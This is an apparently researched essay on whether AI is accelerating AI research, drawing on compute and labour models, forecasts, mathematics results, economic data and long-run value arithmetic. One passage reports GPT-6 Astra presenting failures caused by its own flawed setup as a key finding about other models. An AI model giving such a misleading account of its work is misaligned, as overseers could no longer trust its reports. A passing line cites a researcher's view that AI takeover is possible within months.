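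Even 9% is probably too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half, the return falls to about 4% a point. But the threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, $r$ is 2.1 and each point has to add only about 7%. The 9% is also an average over a period in which, according to the paper, the return was probably rising. The calculation is some evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026, but little evidence about 2027.

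### Cotra's derivation

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic and inferring the labour that would explain it. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. METR found no increase in the growth rate of training compute, so algorithms must have supplied all the extra growth. If algorithms used to supply a share $a$ of the growth, they must now improve $(1+a)/a$ times as fast to double the total. A share of one half gives 3 and a share of two-thirds gives 2.5, the two ends of Cotra's range. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the share is about 0.4 and algorithms must improve about 3.5 times as fast, so the range may be slightly low.

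Cotra widens the range to 2–3 and squares it to get her 4- to 9-fold rise in labour. Squaring is right only if labour and experiment compute carry equal weight, with an exponent of 0.5 each. If labour's exponent is 0.55, as in a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the rise is 3.5- to 7.4-fold.

Those numbers apply only at the moment the speed-up begins, because easy ideas run out faster after that. Suppose algorithms and research effort each used to triple every year, so that $r = 1$. At three times the old pace, algorithms improve 27-fold in a year ($3^3$), so effort also has to grow 27-fold. Hiring and new chips supply a factor of 3, and AI has to supply the remaining factor of 9. With labour at half weight, this requires labour uplift to rise 81-fold within the year. If $r$ is 2, a ninefold rise is enough.

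Cotra's guess of roughly tenfold uplift today allows for several months of this. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12-fold from internal models, though people have misjudged their own uplift before. If AI had driven the whole speed-up since October 2025, $r = 1$ would imply a far larger uplift than anyone reports. So either $r$ is higher than 1 or other causes produced much of the early speed-up.

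A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because people get in each other's way and some tasks have to wait for others. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

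Davidson tests that condition by splitting the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report raised Davidson's estimate of the first link's strength most, because labour seems to have risen a great deal for about two years' worth of ECI progress. It raised the estimate for the third link a little, since part of the speed-up came from progress getting easier. Doubting that AI caused the speed-up is a reason to raise the estimate for the third link instead, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Davidson learned least about the second link, which a shortage of compute would weaken, and concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

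### Compute for experiments

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced an earlier version of the economics paper in a July note for METR (2026). They listed factors that could limit acceleration, including compute, data and skills that help with only some kinds of research. They did not find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also called their calibration very loose.

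Experiment compute is probably the most important of these brakes. An estimate for 2024 attributes about 90% of OpenAI's research compute to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The danger is that AI will produce far more ideas than anyone has chips to test. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, this time between labour $L$ and experiment compute $E$:

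$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Cotra's formula is the case $\sigma = 1$. Holding experiment compute fixed and raising labour gives the following increases in research effort.

| How well labour replaces compute | Labour x10 | Labour x100 | Labour x1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly ($\sigma = 1/2$) | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
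| Somewhat better ($\sigma = 2/3$) | 2.3x | 3.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | None |

The three rows give fairly similar results for a tenfold uplift but very different ones for a thousandfold uplift, so a twofold speed-up is little help in predicting what happens next. Davidson takes METR's finding as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps, but thinks it quite possible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but the result was inconclusive.

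Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions even the evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. If AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. Counting that compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of 80%. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives because the company has not published how much compute its experiments use. If the argument is right, nobody has yet observed how much extra labour speeds up research without extra compute.

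AI agents that do research also need chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, about every month. At that pace, agents would soon compete with experiments for hardware. More efficient hardware eases this competition somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

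More agents may not help much if their work overlaps. METR had agents try to speed up the NanoGPT contest's training code and measured the gains from each extra dollar. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed. That was in July, and newer models may keep improving the code for longer. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that research also needs ways to divide work among many researchers and combine the results. Such methods have usually kept up with the supply of researchers, but they might not if that supply exploded. Anthropic's agent teams are an early attempt to extend these methods.

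### Chips, power and money

These constraints would slow AI research less if companies could keep buying chips at the current rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023.

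The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the chip industry's output because they have taken a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. Soon after that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total supply.

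Continued fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from a starting point that could be $1 trillion in 2027, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, since a company with constant spending can still add chips and train new models.

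Other limits may arrive sooner. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in early 2026. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, but only if enough chips are available.

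A slowdown in compute growth would be hard to offset. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. Researchers would have to find these improvements while their compute for experiments also grew more slowly.

Anthropic shows no sign of a slowdown yet. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Revenue helps pay for this, and rose from an annualised $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. Better models bring in revenue that buys more compute, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and power stations.

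### Data and gains that need scale

Researchers disagree about whether data will become scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite one view that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, in which case data should not run short. They also cite the opposite view that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering out bad text is largely a one-time gain, but companies can keep producing material for later training, and AI can help them make it. There are almost no public estimates of what companies spend on data, so it's hard to say how close a shortage is.

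Algorithms' dependence on scale is a more difficult problem for the loop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 adds nothing, so better algorithms discovered by AI researchers would be useless until the company bought more chips.

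Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute were fixed, AI researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. No one knows how many such methods exist, and past data can't show it because the leading companies have never had to search without growing compute.

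### Forecasts of automated research

In February 2026, a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he did not expect this in 2026 but thought a demonstration with a weaker model might come within a year or two.

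The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has explained its assumptions in unusual detail. In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. Their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. One simple version of the forecast started from a coding uplift of 2x, assumed that the gain above 1x would double every five months, and put the automated coder at 20x. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

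After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A SAR is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Method | SAR arrives |
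|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July–September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating tasks at its recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, using only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up from AI today | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The projection for research taste doesn't need further acceleration, so the 2027 forecast doesn't depend entirely on the feedback loop. But the methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's own surveys and METR's largely redacted case for AI's role, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If AI accounts for half the acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up from AI is about 1.45x instead of 1.7x.

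The February date is the weakest of the predictions. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. Keeping only the simulations that match such a surprising result selects the fastest ones, but the surprise may mean that the model is wrong. When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a 1.2x speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

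Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious mainly because small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to large differences in dates. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

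Sceptics disagree about how much AI is already accelerating research. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. That view was easier to defend before Anthropic's speed-up. A stronger sceptical position accepts that AI already accelerates research but doubts that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the plateau in METR's NanoGPT runs and the gains that need scale all support this position. On this view, companies have a few more years of rapid growth in compute, and progress will slow if AI has not taken over most of the research by then.

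## Results in science, work and the economy, and the record of forecasts

If AI is improving faster in general, people who never look at benchmarks should eventually notice. Mathematicians already have, but employers and economists have seen much smaller changes. This is partly because models still fail at a lot of ordinary work and partly because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new tool.

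### Mathematics in 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that others had already published.

In May 2026 Bloom helped verify a real discovery by another OpenAI model. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than $n$. The model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he conjectured.

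OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra produced new results on ten long-standing problems. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at list prices. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) recounts that in September OpenAI announced a solution by one of its models to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward.

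On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. An OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles, followed in November. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*. The same month, Anthropic posted a Claude model's argument that VP ≠ VNP, formalized in the proof-checking language Lean, as Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*. Whether VP equals VNP is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. If they differ, some polynomials with short descriptions take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. Google has also reported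 advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

### What a count of solved problems can show

These results show that AI can do original mathematics of the highest quality. They are much less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving, because the number of problems a model solves depends on how many it tries. Willison (2026) complained in August that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. For the October release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, put the number of problems tried at about 4,000, most of them with a single prompt. The model made progress on 9% of them.

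An earlier contest, First Proof, also has a known number of attempts. In February, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran a model on all ten. It first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

Between February and October, the number of successes rose from 5 to 372, while the success rate fell from 50% to 9%. Neither change is strong evidence about the pace of progress. OpenAI tried about 400 times as many problems in October, and they were of a different kind, since the First Proof mathematicians had already solved the February ones. February's score of five out of ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

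Steady progress can produce a burst of solved problems that looks like a sudden leap in ability. Suppose the difficulties of 4,000 open problems follow a bell curve, and a model's ability rises by one standard deviation each year. When its ability is three standard deviations below the average difficulty, it can solve about 5 of the problems. It solves 86 more the next year, 544 more the year after that, and another 1,365 in the third year.

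A fair test of pace would give each new model the same problems, with the same budget and instructions. Open problems suit this test poorly because their solutions, once found, soon enter the training data of later models. Problems with secret answers work better, but models can quickly reach the point of solving nearly all of them. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with known answers, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

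The results may also come faster than people can use them. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and learn from the argument. The written version of the Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long.

Scientists in other fields report a similar problem. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 1.2 times as much. However, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Generating ideas faster therefore adds less to science than it seems to, at least until laboratories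 can run more experiments.

### Work that people grade by hand

Most work can't be checked automatically, as a formal proof can. To test models on ordinary office work, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, short research reports and plans for new experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and a single attempt without human help.

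Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models' work against the standard they apply to colleagues. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The failures included serious errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

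In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor, although it had gained about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, which was 17 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1, and had gained 8 points on the index. The comparison suggests that a rise in benchmark scores can bring a large improvement in practical work or none, though with so few tasks, luck could explain part of the difference.

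A model can meet 82% of the criteria and still complete no task to the required standard, because one bad mistake can make a report unusable. If each task had ten criteria and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten on about 14% of tasks.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Tasks that meet all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

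A model that improved steadily would seem almost useless for a long time and then quickly take over a large share of the tasks. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the change would be less abrupt than in the table. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

AI performance on paid freelance work is beginning a similar rise. The Remote Labor Index covers 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best AI agent at the index's launch. The newer models also had better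 supporting software, so not all of the gain came from the models themselves. The index is too new to show whether the rate of improvement has changed, but it does show rapid gains on work that people judge by eye.

### Investment, GDP and productivity

Spending is accelerating. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculated in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the yearly capital spending of five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, an average increase of about 33% a year. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would double the total in one year. This spending reflects what the companies expect AI to do, so it is weak evidence of what AI can already do.

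The AI boom has had a small effect on the American economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre investment had followed its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly three-quarters of it went on imports, mostly computers, which do not add to American output. Rising share prices also made households richer and encouraged them to spend, which brought the combined effect to about 0.6%.

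Both figures measure demand. A data centre adds to GDP when builders get paid for it, even if nobody uses the computers inside. AI's usefulness would appear in productivity, the amount people produce per hour, and Furman calls the signs of a gain there "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff similarly found that American productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They did most of their analysis in June, before the autumn's models were released.

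A capable technology can have little visible effect on productivity figures if people use it for only a small share of their work. Todd reports that people used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for those tasks by a quarter, it would save 1.4% of all working time. That gain would have built up over three years, so ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide it. A model twice as good would not change the total much unless people also used it for more of their work.

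### What customers pay

Revenue responds faster than productivity, and Todd considers it the hardest benchmark to game because customers have to pay. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore wanted to see what happened once Anthropic overtook OpenAI and could no longer grow by taking OpenAI's customers.

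Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, with annualised revenue of around $65 billion by September, according to Todd. OpenAI's growth may have stalled. Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have added about $12 billion in that time. But OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing", and two flat months could be a pause. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so a plateau at one company is weak evidence about whether its models are improving more slowly.

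### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a general explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better models from developing useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. They argue that adoption sets the pace of AI's effect on the world, however quickly the models improve, because people need time to learn, companies to reorganise and institutions to change their rules.

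Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to matter about as much as electricity did.

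The evidence from 2026 mostly fits their argument. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. This does not show what is holding firms back. If the obstacle is mainly organisational, better models will not help much and the lag could last for decades. If the models are not good enough yet, firms could hand over a lot of work soon after the models improve, as Epoch AI did with its charts. Epoch AI's example probably understates the organisational obstacles, because a small research group full of AI enthusiasts can change its habits more easily than a hospital or a bank.

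The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI researchers adopt AI very quickly. In five months at Anthropic, AI went from leading almost no kinds of research task to leading about a quarter of them. An AI company has the tools before anyone else, employs people who know how to use them, and can often try a new method without waiting for a regulator or a customer. If AI speeds up the invention of better AI, slow adoption by hospitals and banks will not stop that process.

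Quick adoption does not guarantee a large effect. In spring 2026 Todd cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain the researchers reported. Todd calculated that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs chips. METR's later findings suggest a larger effect by autumn.

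The wider economy also limits AI research through funding. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capital spending in 2026 will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so they increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors. If customers adopt AI too slowly to repay that investment, the companies will have less to spend on the chips that researchers need. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would then apply to invention too, a few years later.

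### The record of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by informed people, including himself, and found that almost all of them had underestimated progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
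| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | Navier–Stokes solution announced in September 2026 |

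Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the mathematics results, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

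Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who overrate AI in general would have made the opposite errors, so the record is consistent with capabilities improving quickly and institutions changing slowly.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of change in the scenario would take about 18 months. By July, further data had raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%, at which a year of change would take about 16 months.

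The results behind this average vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the scenario's 85%, and AI was also helping researchers less than the scenario had assumed. The average also depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category gives 75% for the original 2025 data. Even 65% is a very good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction.

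### Why a beaten forecast is not an acceleration

Progress can outpace a forecast without accelerating, because the forecast may have assumed too slow a rate. In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the old rate was 8 points a year and the new one 15, that would mean predicting about 11.5. If progress continued at 15, the forecast would fall 3.5 points further behind every year, without any new acceleration.

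Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was too low for the same reason. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she explains that she started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She added a few hours in case the recent, faster trend was real. If she had assumed a doubling every four months, she would have predicted about 50 hours. In February she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, which requires a doubling roughly every three months. METR had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, so even the revised forecast did not assume further acceleration.

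Progress can also fall short of a forecast while accelerating, so a shortfall is no evidence against acceleration. In *AI 2027*, for example, progress keeps speeding up. A world that followed the same path at a constant 65% of the pace would also accelerate, but it would fall further behind the scenario's dates every month.

A forecast tests for acceleration only if it correctly extends the existing trend. Todd came close to doing this by the end of 2025. By then he had stopped hedging between the two trends and had learned to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts were more accurate after that. In October 2026, his prediction of a six-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year still seemed on track. If progress outside Anthropic had sped up sharply again during 2026, forecasts based on the faster trend should have started to fail,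 and most of his had not.

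## What speed alone does to the long-run future

If the shorter forecasts are right, AI that can do all of AI research will arrive years earlier than most people expected. A few years make a large difference to someone with an illness that AI might help cure, or with a job it might take. But they may make almost no difference over the whole future of humanity, unless arriving early also changes the eventual outcome. Philosophers and economists broadly agree on the arithmetic. They disagree mainly about what is likely to cause extinction and how much future lives count.

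### The cost of a second's delay

The case for hurrying looks strongest to someone who thinks very far ahead. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) supposed that people will eventually settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly $10^{13}$ (ten trillion) stars. If each could support $10^{10}$ people, every second of delay would mean losing more than $10^{13}$ potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second. Bringing technology forward by one second would then seem to do more good than almost any charity.

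Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. Raising the chance of ever settling them by one percentage point is worth 1% of the whole future, or 10 million years out of every billion. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

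This conclusion holds even with large errors in the star counts, but it depends on the ethical views that creating happy people is good in itself and that a life in the distant future counts for about as much as one today.

### Arriving sooner or arriving somewhere else

In the philosophy thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished two lasting effects an action can have. It can speed up development, moving the world faster along the same path, or it can cause a trajectory change, putting the world on a different path. Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, because someone else would soon have invented it. The US Constitution caused a trajectory change, because the particular men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to amend.

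By this test, a company that builds a powerful AI system six months before its rivals has mainly sped up progress. If its early choices become a standard that nobody can later undo, it has also changed the trajectory.

Beckstead counts extinction as the most extreme trajectory change, but includes much smaller ones. A lasting shift in values might make the whole future a thousandth better or worse, and causing one might be easier than preventing a catastrophe.

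Speed can also affect the trajectory indirectly. Beckstead imagined a century with a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this causes extinction. If the same development took 99 years, the chance of war might be 1% lower in relative terms. The risk of extinction would then fall by $0.01^4$, or one in a hundred million. With an expected future of 10 billion years, a speed-up of only one year would add 100 expected years of civilization. Beckstead made up these numbers, and accepts that an equally rough estimate could show speed losing 100 years instead. Still, the calculation suggests that the effect of speed on risk, good or bad, easily outweighs the benefit of reaching the same point a year earlier.

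### Value as the area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turned these ideas into a general method. Let $v(t)$ be the value of everything happening to humanity at time $t$, and let $\tau$ be the date at which humanity ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt$$

What counts as value depends on one's ethics. It could be happiness alone, or it could include knowledge, art or equality. The method requires only that value can be added up over time. Ord gives later years the same weight as earlier ones.

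Ord then considers four simple ways to alter the curve. An advancement shifts it left, so everything happens earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up squeezes it horizontally, so the lead over the original timeline keeps growing. A gain adds the same amount to its height at every date, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a constant factor.

Suppose that value rises steadily from 1 to 10 units a year over the next century, then stays at 10 until humanity ends in year 1,000. The first century is worth 550 and the remaining 900 years are worth 9,000, so the total is 9,550, an average of 9.55 a year.

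If everything happens one year earlier, people skip the coming year, which is worth about 1. What they get in return depends on the end date. If humanity still ends in year 1,000, they get an extra year at the final level of 10, for a net gain of about 9. If the end also comes a year earlier, nothing replaces the year they skipped, and they lose about 1. For a small advancement of $\delta t$ years, the change in total value is

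$$\delta V \approx (v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta t \;\;\text{(end fixed)}, \qquad \delta V \approx -v_0\,\delta t \;\;\text{(end moves)}$$

where $v_0$ is the value of a year now and $v_\tau$ the value of a year at the end. The table applies Ord's formulas to the example, and adds a cut in the risk of extinction for comparison.

| Change | Effect if the end is fixed | Effect if the end moves |
|---|---|---|
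| Everything happens one year earlier | +9 | −1 |
| Progress is 1% faster throughout | +4.5 | −95 |
| Every year is better by 0.1 units | +100 | Does not apply |
| Every year is 1% better | +96 | Does not apply |
| Extinction risk at year 100 falls by one percentage point | +90 | Does not apply |

A one-point cut in risk is worth about ten times as much as a one-year advancement, and the ratio grows with the length of the future. If humanity lasted 10,000 years instead of 1,000, the advancement would still gain about 9, because neither formula contains $\tau$, but the cut in risk would be worth 990. Ord estimates that if humanity lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term dangers.

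The permanent speed-up does surprisingly little good in this example. It builds up a one-year lead by year 100, and after that there is nothing better to reach. If the end also comes earlier, people spend 1% less time at every level of value, and the loss is ten times the gain from the advancement with a fixed end.

Gains and enhancements look very valuable, but few real improvements count as either, because most would have happened later anyway. Ord points out that people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first made it happen sooner but didn't permanently change history. Preventing extinction clearly does make a permanent difference, because nobody can make up for extinction later.

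### What ends humanity

Economists usually treat progress as a lasting benefit because they assume that the future never ends, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's improvement is borrowed from the next and the debt never comes due. If the future is finite and progress makes it end earlier, advancing progress by a year lets people reach the best years sooner, but they lose one of the good early years.

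An asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast people progressed. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy depend on what people do, so faster progress could make them happen sooner. The clearest example is a technology that leads to extinction soon after its invention, because inventing it a year earlier would bring extinction forward by a year.

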